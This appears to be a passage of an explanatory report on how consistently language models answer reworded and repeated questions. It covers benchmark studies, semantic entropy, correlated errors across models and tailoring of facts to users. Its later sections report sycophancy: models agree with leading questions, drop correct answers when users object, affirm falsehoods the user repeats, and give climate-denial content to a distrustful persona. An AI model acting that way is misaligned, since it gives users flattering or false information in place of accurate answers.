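On SimpleQA, the majority result differed from GPT-4.1's original grade on about one question in seven, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out, so accuracy moved by only a tenth of a point. The small Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA either way, even though 23.1% of its grades changed.

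Not all of these changes are contradictions. On the two factual sets, a model may answer one wording and decline to answer another, which changes its grade but isn't a contradiction. This could greatly affect the result for GPT-4o, which declined to answer more than half of a sample of SimpleQA questions, and have less effect for GPT-4.1, which declined about one in ten. The grades can also hide contradictions. If a model names a different wrong person for each wording, both answers are graded "incorrect" and count as agreement. Grade changes are a better measure of contradiction on the maths sets, where different grades usually mean two results that cannot both be right. By that measure, GPT-4.1 contradicted itself on about 15% of the school maths problems, though it got 94% of them right in their original wording.

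The newest of the 13 models in Faghih and colleagues' July 2026 paper date from spring 2025, so current models are probably more consistent. Within the Qwen 3 series, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered 47.6% of the school maths problems correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. The largest, with 32 billion, did so on 16.5%. Letting these models reason at length before answering also improved their accuracy and consistency on average, although many answers still changed with the wording. In some cases a model could answer an extra 30% of questions correctly in at least one wording, so the researchers tried having models reword questions themselves.

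A larger study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six standard benchmarks. Each model answered every question in its original wording and in five paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini. On average, the models gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15 to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. For about 2 to 6%, they chose at least three of the four options across the six wordings.

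Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse and only one did better. The researchers suspect that some models had seen the original questions during training, which would inflate their scores on the original wording. But the ranking of the models barely changed. Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Someone choosing between models can therefore trust a benchmark's ranking more than its scores.

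Among the larger models in the study, those with higher accuracy were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among the smaller ones, the correlation was −0.51, so the less accurate models tended to be more consistent. Some weak models may be consistent because they pick the same option number for every question. This would explain why four of the weakest had the same scores as one another on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%.

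Lunardi and colleagues told their paraphrasing program to avoid negation and keep the meaning the same, but real users also hint at the answer they want. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes/no questions by replacing words with synonyms or opposites and by adding phrases that invite agreement. Many models said "Yes" more often when the question invited agreement. They had particular trouble with opposites, where "Is the shop open?" becomes "Is the shop closed?" and the correct answer reverses. The researchers found signs of the same tendencies in models trained only to predict text, so later training had not fully removed them.

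The effect of a leading question depends on the model, and some recent models resist it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) gave 106 models the same statements ending in either "right?" or "maybe?" In the main version of the test, 103 of the models agreed more often with "maybe?", and the average gap across all 106 was 27.3 percentage points. Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, agreed 32 points less often when the user sounded sure and 14 points more often when the user sounded unsure. Part of the gap between the two endings involves no contradiction, because "I should do this, maybe?" is a weaker claim than "I should do this, right?", and a model can accept the first and reject the second. But in a version of the test where this explanation applies less, the gap was still 20.6 points.

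Rewording a question seems to do little harm to consistency when people ask for an explanation of a well-documented subject. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) used 15 questions about bird flu, based on what people were asking online, and ran five versions of each question 30 times each. Both models gave answers with the same central meaning throughout. For GPT-5, consistency scores were higher across wordings than across repeats of a single wording on 13 of the 15 questions, so there was no sign that rewording made its answers less stable. However, two long explanations can score high for overall similarity and still disagree about a dose or a date.

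### Repeats

The most widely reported figure for repeated questions comes from *Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025), which tested ChatGPT on 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journals, such as claims about what makes customers buy. The researchers asked ChatGPT ten times, with an identical prompt, whether each hypothesis was true or false, and compared its answers with the published findings. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

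Some press coverage misreported the result. Ammon News' *Study finds ChatGPT gets science wrong more often than you think*, for example, put the share of consistent answers at only about 73%. That figure, 72.9% before rounding, is the share of hypotheses that GPT-5 mini judged correctly all ten times. It judged another 13.9% wrongly all ten times, so its answers were consistent on 86.8% of the hypotheses, which is the consistency figure Cicek and colleagues give. The confusion may have started with Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*. Its statement that ChatGPT "consistently estimated only 73% of the statements accurately" is correct but easy to misread.

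GPT-5 mini changed its answer at least once on 13.2% of the hypotheses, down from 19.8% for GPT-3.5 a year earlier. Someone who asked only twice would see fewer contradictions. If nine of the ten answers agree, 9 of the 45 possible pairs conflict, and if the answers split five to five, 25 do. The chance that two answers to a randomly chosen hypothesis conflict is therefore between 13.2% × 9/45 and 13.2% × 25/45, or roughly 3 to 7%.

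Consistent mistakes were a bigger problem. GPT-5 mini was wrong 20% of the time on average, and 13.9 of those 20 percentage points came from hypotheses it got wrong all ten times. About 70% of its errors would therefore have gone unnoticed however often someone repeated the question. Most of these probably came from a tendency to answer "true", since it correctly judged only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. The task is also unusual, because guessing an experiment's result from a single sentence is closer to forecasting than to recalling a fact. Cicek and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the published findings may be wrong.

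Model size affects consistency when a question is repeated as well as when it is reworded. Pinhanez (2026) reports that small models, with 2 to 10 billion parameters, typically gave consistent answers to between 50% and 85% of questions when each question was asked repeatedly. Models with 50 to 80 billion parameters appeared to be much more consistent.

Answers change less often in tests that put real users' questions to more recent models. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, took 270 requests for advice about digital security and privacy from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They sent each request ten times to each of five models at default settings, which included reasoning and web search for the three commercial models. They then extracted the sentences directly relevant to the question and used a separate program to score whether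 the sentences from one run implied those from another. They counted a question as consistently answered if its average score over all 45 pairs of runs was above 0.5.

By this standard, Llama 4 answered 97.4% of the questions consistently, GPT-5.5 97.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 92.2% and Qwen 3 89.6%. Llama 4 was the most consistent but gave the worst advice, averaging 6.71 out of 10 for quality compared with 8.67 for GPT-5.5. In one answer it mistook "dox", which means publishing someone's private details, for the antibiotic doxycycline.

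These percentages could overstate or understate how often models contradict themselves. Because the score is an average, a question can pass even if one or two of its ten answers contradict the rest. It can also fail because some answers are more specific than others. Kim and colleagues give an example of each kind of disagreement. When they asked whether HTTPS (the padlock in a browser's address bar) makes a site safe, one answer from Claude Opus 4.7 said that it guarantees both encryption and the identity of the site's domain, and another said that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality. When they asked about file permissions on Linux, two answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the same defaults, but only one also suggested stricter settings for private data.

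A test of how consistently a model evaluates research papers gave a similar result. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 repeatedly answered eight questions about each of two papers on microbes and cancer, and the researchers rated 443 of its 480 responses (92.3%) as stable. On several of the multiple-choice questions where its answer varied, it switched between the view of most experts and that of an expert who disagreed. Those questions may have been close calls, but the two answers still conflict.

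Claude Opus 5, one of the newest models, showed the largest swing in any of these tests. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) used 30 pairs of engineering problems, each with one solvable version and one made impossible by a flaw. In three runs, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems, but it rejected only 12 when the researchers collected a new set of answers later. It must have reversed its verdict on at least 17 problems between its best run and the last one. Its score on the solvable versions barely changed, from 29 to 28.

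Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, 29, 28 and then 27 of the flawed problems in the same four runs. The researchers could not establish why Opus 5's fourth result was so different from its first three, which were similar. Anthropic may have changed the model before the fourth run, or Opus 5 may vary more than the first three runs suggested.

### Chatbots in daily use

Companies update their chatbots and facts change, so testers also need to repeat the same questions over time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff assessed answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They considered a chatbot consistent if it gave materially the same answer on different days and in different wordings.

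Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Twenty-two questions are too few to give a precise rate of contradiction, but the results suggest that outright reversals are uncommon on subjects like these.

The chatbots also sometimes presented old information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied across the UK. Asking the same question every day would not reveal these mistakes if the chatbot repeated them each time. A chatbot that corrected an outdated benefit rate during the week would look less consistent than one that kept giving the old rate. Full Fact could distinguish these cases because it scored accuracy and timeliness separately from consistency.

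### Why the rates differ

The table converts the main results into the share of questions on which a model's answers differed or conflicted.

| Source | What the researchers compared | Models | Share of questions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and Chen | Five logical versions | From o4-mini to GPT-5.4-mini | From 2–3% to 39–40% |
| *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* | A question and its negation | Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 | 37–71% |
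| Faghih and colleagues | Several wordings | GPT-4.1 | 8–30%, including refusals |
| Lunardi and colleagues | Six wordings | Average of 34 older models | 15–30% |
| Cicek and colleagues | Ten repeats | GPT-5 mini | 13% |
| Kim and colleagues | Ten repeats | Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 3–10% |
| *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* | Four runs on flawed problems | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 | At least 7% and at least 57% |

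Contradiction rates vary partly with the number of answers compared, so a rate is hard to interpret without that number. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a yes/no question 98% of the time and the opposite answer 2% of the time. Two runs will conflict 3.9% of the time, but ten runs will include at least one conflict 18.3% of the time. Lunardi and colleagues saw this effect in their data, where every extra paraphrase increased the number of questions with more than one answer.

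Whether inconsistency is counted by response or by question can matter just as much. When GPT-5 evaluated the two cancer papers, 7.7% of its 480 responses departed from the stable pattern. Those departures affected 5 of the 16 questions, so 31% of the questions received inconsistent answers.

The rate also depends heavily on how hard the questions are. GPT-4.1's rate was almost four times as high on obscure facts as on competition maths, in tests by the same researchers using the same method. A small change in wording can switch a model's answer when it assigns similar probabilities to two answers, but is unlikely to when it is almost certain of one. A benchmark of hard questions will therefore produce a high rate even for a good model.

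Settings and versions account for much of the remaining variation. Turning on reasoning cut GPT-5.4-mini's failure rate on Gu and Chen's families from 39.7% to 14.6%, a larger difference than that between most of the models in their study. A company that leaves reasoning off to save money is in effect using a less consistent model than the one it may have read about.

None of these studies used a representative sample of what people ask chatbots. Kim and colleagues probably come closest for practical advice, because they took their questions from real conversations and left the models at their default settings. Their figure of 3 to 10% still depends on how they distinguished conflicting advice from advice that is just less detailed.

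## Is an answer that stays the same more likely to be correct?

Most of a model's answers stay the same when someone repeats the question. Whether these answers deserve more trust than the ones that change depends on where the model's errors come from.

If you ask a model where an obscure politician was born and it has learned nothing about him, it has to guess, and three runs might produce Lyon, Ghent and Turin. Wrong guesses rarely match because there are so many wrong cities. But if the model learned that he was born in Lyon from a widely copied web page that was wrong, every run will probably repeat the error.

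In a hypothetical set of 100 such questions, the model answers 60 correctly every time. On 15 it repeats a mistake it has learned, and on the other 25 its answers vary so much that ten runs never all agree. If all ten runs agree, the probability that the answer is right is 60 out of 75, or 80%. A hundred runs would not raise that figure, because the model would still repeat the learned mistakes every time.

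Agreement is weaker evidence when there are few possible answers. Two random guesses agree half the time on a yes/no question, but only one time in 20 when choosing among 20 cities.

In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) measure how much a model's errors depend on wording. They calculate the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. For a model with 80% accuracy, this probability ranges from 68% (0.8² + 0.2²), if the errors fall at random like those of the erratic model described earlier, to 100%, if they stay on the same problems like the steady model's. The models they tested on 1,000 commonsense problems made some errors that changed with the wording and some that didn't.

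### Cross-examining a model

Researchers usually judge a warning signal like this by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Wu and colleagues liken the cross-contextual consistency (C3) test to cross-examination. It compares 30 answers to a question asked on its own with 30 answers to the same question asked after a neutral sentence on the same topic. GPT-4.1 writes the sentences, and a filter discards any that are too similar to earlier ones.

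For short answers the comparison is simple. If *p*ᵢ is the share of runs that give answer *i* without the added sentence and *q*ᵢ is the share with it, then, apart from a small correction for sample size,

C3 = 1 − ½ Σ(*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)².

In the Buckingham Palace problem, the model has to subtract 295 visitors from 317. Suppose it answers 22 in 90% of runs without the sentence about the castle and in 60% of runs with it. In the other runs, it adds the numbers and gets 612. Its C3 score is then 1 − ½(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.91.

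The method depends on the added sentences being neutral. Wu and colleagues tested 26 models and found that the sentences did not systematically raise or lower the number of correct answers. The exact sentence doesn't seem to matter much. On SimpleQA, random snippets of web text worked nearly as well as GPT-4.1's sentences, with an AUROC of 0.801 compared with 0.823.

The table gives the average AUROC over 16 models from 2024 and 2025, all run at temperature 1. Wu and colleagues counted a model as right on a question if at least half of its runs were correct.

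| Benchmark | C3 | Agreement across repeats | Agreement across rewordings | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
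| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

All three kinds of consistency predicted correctness better than asking the model how confident it was, which was close to useless. But how well they predicted it depended heavily on the task. Consistency was a good guide to correctness in arithmetic but only slightly better than guessing in statistics.

One of the statistics questions suggests why. House values in a city have a standard deviation of $23,000, and the assessment office raises every value by $5,000. The standard deviation stays at $23,000 because every value rises by the same amount. A model that has learned to add the increase will answer $28,000, probably every time. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions on which the models' answers were consistent but wrong. They attribute this to misconceptions that many models share.

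The results behind these averages also vary widely between models. On the statistics questions, C3 reached 0.793 for Llama 3.1 405B but only 0.493 for GPT-4.1 nano. Wu and colleagues conclude that C3 becomes more informative as models become more capable, but their SimpleQA results don't fit this. On SimpleQA, the AUROC was 0.942 for the smallest Llama model and 0.674 for the largest. This may be because the smallest model gets only a few very famous facts right, and those answers are easy to tell apart from its guesses.

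Agreement across rewordings did slightly worse than agreement across repeats on all six benchmarks. Wu and colleagues blame the paraphrasing programs, which sometimes change a question's meaning. However, this comparison is unreliable.

On SVAMP, the rewording figure is exactly 0.020 below the repeat figure for all 16 models, and 16 separate measurements would hardly ever give the same difference.

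A high AUROC means that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. A stable answer may still be more likely wrong than right when wrong answers are far more numerous, because many of them will also score high. Average precision captures this better. It is roughly the share of correct answers among those scoring above a cut-off, averaged over all possible cut-offs. For C3 it was 0.936 on SVAMP but 0.389 on SimpleQA, where the models got most questions wrong.

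### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that looks for errors using only a model's repeated answers to the same question. It is meant to detect what the paper calls confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked repeatedly for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, in response to the same prompt.

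Their method samples ten answers and groups those that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.61 if they split seven to three, and 2.30 if they all differ in meaning.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790. A version that treated every difference in wording as a disagreement scored 0.691. Semantic entropy sometimes grouped answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in others, the method treated the model as uncertain.

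Farquhar and colleagues warned that semantic entropy does not help with errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions from its training data. But the method worked well on the models they tested, such as LLaMA 2, so they thought a large share of errors were arbitrary.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated self-consistent errors from errors that vary. They took each model's most probable answer, sampled 15 more, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, depending on the model and the questions, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The second result almost follows from the definition, because a self-consistent error has an entropy of zero and no correct answer can score lower.

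More importantly, they found that larger models in the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. If that pattern continues, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that repeating the question cannot reveal. Most of GPT-5 mini's errors on research hypotheses also repeated, which fits this pattern.

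Semantic entropy also did badly in a September 2026 test on a newer model, GPT-5.4. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) applied it to seven sets of questions and found AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62. Across the study, the share of wrong answers whose samples all fell into a single group ranged from 39% on ambiguous trivia questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

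Part of the problem was how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They used a general measure of text similarity, so two summaries that differed in one figure could end up in the same group. When they skipped the grouping and used the degree of similarity directly, the AUROC for GPT-5.4 on the financial summaries rose from 0.492 to 0.750, because the answers differed in ways that the grouping had hidden.

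On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the same change raised the AUROC only from 0.481 to 0.549, which suggests that GPT-5.4's mistakes there really did repeat. Farquhar and colleagues also used SQuAD, but they didn't show the models the passages, which probably led to more guessing. The probabilities that GPT-5.4 assigned to its own words were a better guide to whether its SQuAD answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.745. Each of the seven sets had only 30 to 200 questions.

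### Why some errors repeat

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors come from misconceptions in the training text or from biases that later training introduces, but they did not test either explanation.

A common misconception could produce a stable error. If thousands of web pages claim that people use only 10% of their brains and far fewer correct the claim, a model may learn to give it a high probability. Repeating the question will then produce the same wrong answer nearly every time. Rewording the question may not change the answer unless the new wording resembles the pages with the correction.

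A bias towards "yes" does not depend on the subject of the question. GPT-5 mini, for example, accepted most of the hypotheses that published research had not supported. A model with this bias looks stable when someone repeats a question or rewords it without changing the correct answer. Reversing the question should expose the bias, because the model will say "yes" both to a claim and to its denial. But a misconception can pass that test, because a model that has learned the myth about brains can say "yes" to the myth and "no" to its denial.

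### When different models agree

Checking a model's answer against a second model may not catch a mistake that both have learned, because companies train their models on much of the same public text.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked for such mistakes in the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* reports that all 37 got 160 of the questions wrong. If they had picked at random from the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 did. (A mistake in the answer key would look exactly the same, so some of these may not be errors at all.)

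*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed with each other more often when both were wrong. Some of the agreement was between closely related models, such as two versions of Llama. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Tan and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The two findings are compatible because they are shares of different totals. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, including 10 that both get wrong, and give the same wrong answer to 8 of those. They agree on 80% of the questions that both get wrong, but only 40% of the first model's errors recur in the second.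 *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a third total, the cases in which at least one model is wrong, which here would give 8 out of 30, or 27%.

In this example, the two models agree on 78 questions and are right on 70 of them. Their agreement raises the probability of a correct answer from 80% to about 90%. If their errors had been independent, it would have risen to at least 94%.

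A second model can also help without answering the question itself. Tan and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen2.5-14B's internal state to detect the model's self-consistent errors on trivia questions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.851. When they also ran the same answers through Llama 3.1 70B and added a probe of its internal state, the AUROC rose to 0.933. Their comparison of second models suggests that a larger one from a different family works best.

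### Stable answers and the reasons given for them

A doctor using a model may need to know why it recommends something. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested whether stable answers come with accurate explanations. They gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, asked each question ten times, and recorded how often the answers agreed.

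The models also had to name the clinical concepts behind their answers. The researchers removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. The faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer. In a case about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o mini cited five concepts. Its answer changed when the researchers removed three of them, including the heart defect but not the facial features, so the score was 0.6.

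Faithfulness scores averaged only 0.233 and tended to be lower when answers were more consistent. The correlation between answer consistency and faithfulness was −0.466 across all 900 combinations of model and question, and it was negative for each of the six models.

This result is about the reasons the models gave, not whether their answers were correct. Correct answers had lower faithfulness scores than wrong ones (0.212 compared with 0.398). The more consistent models in the study tended to be more accurate. MedGemma gave the same answer in 96% of runs and was right 87% of the time, compared with 73% and 55% for OpenBioLLM.

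The correlation may also exaggerate how bad the explanations for stable answers are. A model that gives its usual answer in only 70% of runs will often change its answer when asked again, even if nothing has been removed from the question, and each such change raises the faithfulness score. Bolla and colleagues don't describe repeating the unaltered question as a control for this. Another problem is that easy cases often contain several clues that point to the same diagnosis, so the answer stays the same when one is removed, even if the model was using all of them.

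Bolla and colleagues also warn against relying on agreement between models. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but on average only 8.8% of the concepts that either model cited were cited by both. They take this as a sign that models can reach the same answer through different reasoning. However, the concepts that a single model cited in different runs overlapped by only about 3 to 14%, so the low overlap between models may mostly reflect differences in how they word or select concepts.

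### How much confidence a stable answer adds

Bayes' rule shows how much stability should raise your confidence in an answer. You multiply the odds that the answer is right by the share of right answers that are stable, then divide by the share of wrong answers that are stable.

GPT-5 mini was right about 80% of the time on the research hypotheses, which is odds of 4 to 1. About 91% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones were on hypotheses where it never changed its answer. The odds for a stable answer are therefore 4 × 91/70, or about 5.2 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. Ten runs bought an improvement of only four percentage points. Where its answers varied, GPT-5 mini was right only slightly more than half the time, so a change of answer was a much stronger warning than stability was a reassurance. (This is why some systems decline to answer when their runs disagree.)

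The gain would be larger on a task where wrong answers vary more. In the table, 91% of right answers are stable in every case, and the other two figures change.

| | 70% of wrong answers are stable | 20% of wrong answers are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right 80% of the time | 84% | 95% |
| Model is right 20% of the time | 25% | 53% |

On hard questions, even a stable answer can be more likely to be wrong than right. Measuring how often stable answers are correct requires an answer key, so a hospital or a bank would have to test the model on a sample of its own questions with known answers. The result could change when it switched to a new model.

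## When is it acceptable for a model's answers to differ?

Two answers can differ without either being wrong. The question may have two readings, the facts may have changed between the answers, the right answer may depend on something the user left out, or the request may have many good answers.

| Reason for the difference | Question | Two acceptable answers | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Is a tomato a fruit? | Yes (in botany) and no (in cooking) | Ask about botany and cooking separately |
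| Changed facts | How many members does NATO have? | 31 (in January 2024) and 32 (in April 2024, after Sweden joined) | Put a date in the question |
| Missing condition | Can I buy beer at 18? | Yes (in Britain) and no (in the United States) | Name the country |
| Open-ended request | Which novel should I take on a long flight? | *Middlemarch* and *Dracula* | Check whether both could be good suggestions |

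For the first three, the tester supplies what was missing and asks again several times. If a chatbot always says a tomato is a fruit in botany and never says it is one in cooking, its original answers differed because it read the question in two ways. If it still switches between yes and no after the question specifies botany, it is contradicting itself. This step matters because someone can almost always think up a reading or a condition afterwards that reconciles two answers.

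Ambiguous questions can make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose 10% of the questions in a test have two readings with opposite answers, and a model picks each reading half the time but never makes a mistake. Half of its answer pairs for those questions will conflict, or 5% of all pairs. The formula for average error given earlier would then give an error rate of at least 2.5%, although the true rate is zero. The formula holds only if both answers in a pair should be the same.

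An acceptable difference can still do harm. An 18-year-old in Texas who gets the British answer about beer has bad advice, even though the same answer would be right in London. It would be better for the chatbot to ask where the user lives or to name the country it is assuming. (The two tenants who asked about withholding rent lived in the same city, so a missing condition could not excuse their conflicting answers.)

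When a request is open-ended, a model's suggestions can vary, but the facts it gives about them should not. A chatbot can recommend *Dracula* to one traveller and *Middlemarch* to another, but it contradicts itself if it dates *Dracula* to 1897 in one answer and 1887 in the next.

### Should the facts depend on who is asking?

A chatbot might tell a child that aspirin prevents heart attacks by making blood less likely to clot, and explain to a cardiologist which enzyme aspirin blocks. The answers differ in tone and detail, but both are true. Some facts about a user also change the correct answer. For example, doctors advise against ibuprofen late in pregnancy, so a pregnant user should get different advice about it. A user's politics don't affect how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, so they shouldn't change the answer to that question.

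Tailoring can be harmful even when the answers don't contradict each other. Suppose two users ask about a vaccine, and one gets five facts about the lives it has saved while the other gets five about its side effects. All ten facts can be true together, but the users will probably come away with opposite impressions. One way to check for this is to imagine the users swapping answers. If either would find that the chatbot had left out something important, the tailoring went too far.

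In *Consistency AI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's choice of facts varies between users. They asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, most of them politically contentious, such as abortion, tariffs and vaccines. They made each request 100 times, each time with a description of a different fictional American. The descriptions included details such as age, sex, education and occupation but not political views, so a model could tailor its facts politically only by inferring the person's politics from those details.

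A program then converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as a perfect match. The models' average scores ranged from 0.790 for Mixtral 8x7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, to 0.907 for xAI's Grok-3. Answers about the leaders of the G7 countries were the most similar (0.895), and answers about the job market were the least (0.787). Newer models did not reliably score higher. Grok-3 outscored its successor, Grok-4, and Anthropic's small Claude 3.5 Haiku outscored the much larger Claude Opus 4.1.

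These scores are weak evidence of tailoring. A request for five facts is open-ended, so two lists could have nothing in common and both be right. Every run used a different persona, so a low score could also reflect ordinary variation between runs. Repeating the request with the same persona would help distinguish this variation from tailoring. Banyas and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score of the 19 models, which is useful for ranking them but doesn't establish how much variation is too much.

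Google's Gemma 3 4B gave two personas different answers about the share of older Americans working or looking for work. One answer was that the share was rising steadily, and the other was that it had fallen sharply during the pandemic and had been recovering since. Both could be true of different periods, so this cited contradiction may not be one. The model's answer to a third persona, that people aged 55 to 64 hold the largest share of American jobs, is false regardless of who asks.

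The campaign group Global Witness tested the effect of a user's presumed views more directly in *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), using one fictional user who trusted science and another who distrusted it. Grok gave climate denial content to the distrustful user, according to The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'*. Two personas are enough to show that this tailoring happens, but not how common it is.

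The facts a model gives can also depend on the user's language. In November 2026, the UN agency UNESCO and University College London (UCL) published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report on how well models answer questions about climate change. The researchers tested five of the models in 13 languages (Heath, 2026, *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*). Accuracy averaged 88.6% in English but 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili, according to Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback*. If the questions were the same in every language, the models were right in English and wrong in Swahili on at least one question in ten, though nobody designed them to give Swahili speakers worse information.

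Even tone can affect what people learn. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond when someone seeking information states something false. The models often hid their corrections among affirmative or indirect phrases. In an experiment with 300 people, the structure and wording of a correction were related to how well it changed their beliefs. If a model gives two users the same correction, bluntly to one and after a few compliments to the other, only the first might notice it.

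### Changing an answer after a challenge

A model should change its answer after a user's reply only if the reply gives it a good reason to. "Are you sure?" can lead a model to change its answer, but it gives the model no new information about the subject. If the user instead points out that the model dropped a minus sign in the third line, the model should check that line and change its answer if the user is right.

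An objection without a reason can still be weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and users object to 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, users would object to 9 right ones and 6 wrong ones. An objection should therefore lower the model's confidence from 90% to 60%, so its answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. If the same user says "you're wrong" again, the model's confidence should barely change, because someone who is already convinced would probably repeat the objection whether or not the answer was right.

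A tester can check whether reasons or pressure changed a model's answer by starting a new conversation, presenting both positions with the reasons for each, and asking which is better supported without saying which one the user holds. If the model prefers the user's position there too, the reasons probably persuaded it. If it changes its answer only when a user insists, the cause is pressure. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) recommends a similar method to users who want to correct a model. In its experiments, casual but assertive objections changed models' answers 84.5% of the time, and did so whether the original answers were right or wrong. Objections with full reasoning corrected more errors than those with partial reasoning or only a different answer.

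Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user *sycophancy*. It appears to come partly from training that rewards answers people like, since people tend to like agreement. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reported an early measurement: 10 models changed 46% of their answers when a simulated user challenged them, and accuracy fell by 17%. If that means 17 percentage points, between 17 and about 31 answers in every 100 went from right to wrong. The upper figure applies if all the remaining changes were from wrong to right.

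A model can also lose accuracy when nobody disagrees with it. Dev, Panda and Shrivastava (2025) found that replying "Think again" over nine turns reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash by about 10%.

In 2026, the cardiologist Marvin Slepian and his colleagues at the University of Arizona tested how seven models respond when a user keeps repeating a false statement. They wrote 100 such statements and repeated each one up to 50 times in a single conversation. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which were old by the time the study came out. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform*, GPT-3.5 affirmed the falsehood in 12.3% of its responses and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%, which would be 4 responses out of 5,000. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first but agreed with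 18 of them by the fiftieth repetition.

Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, which the researchers call "reverberation". None of the reasons in the table justifies this, because the statement, the facts and the conversation stayed the same. In the University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, Slepian warns that someone relying on such a model for a critical decision might amputate a leg or not "based simply on chance". That warning fits reverberation, but most of the models rarely affirmed a false statement.

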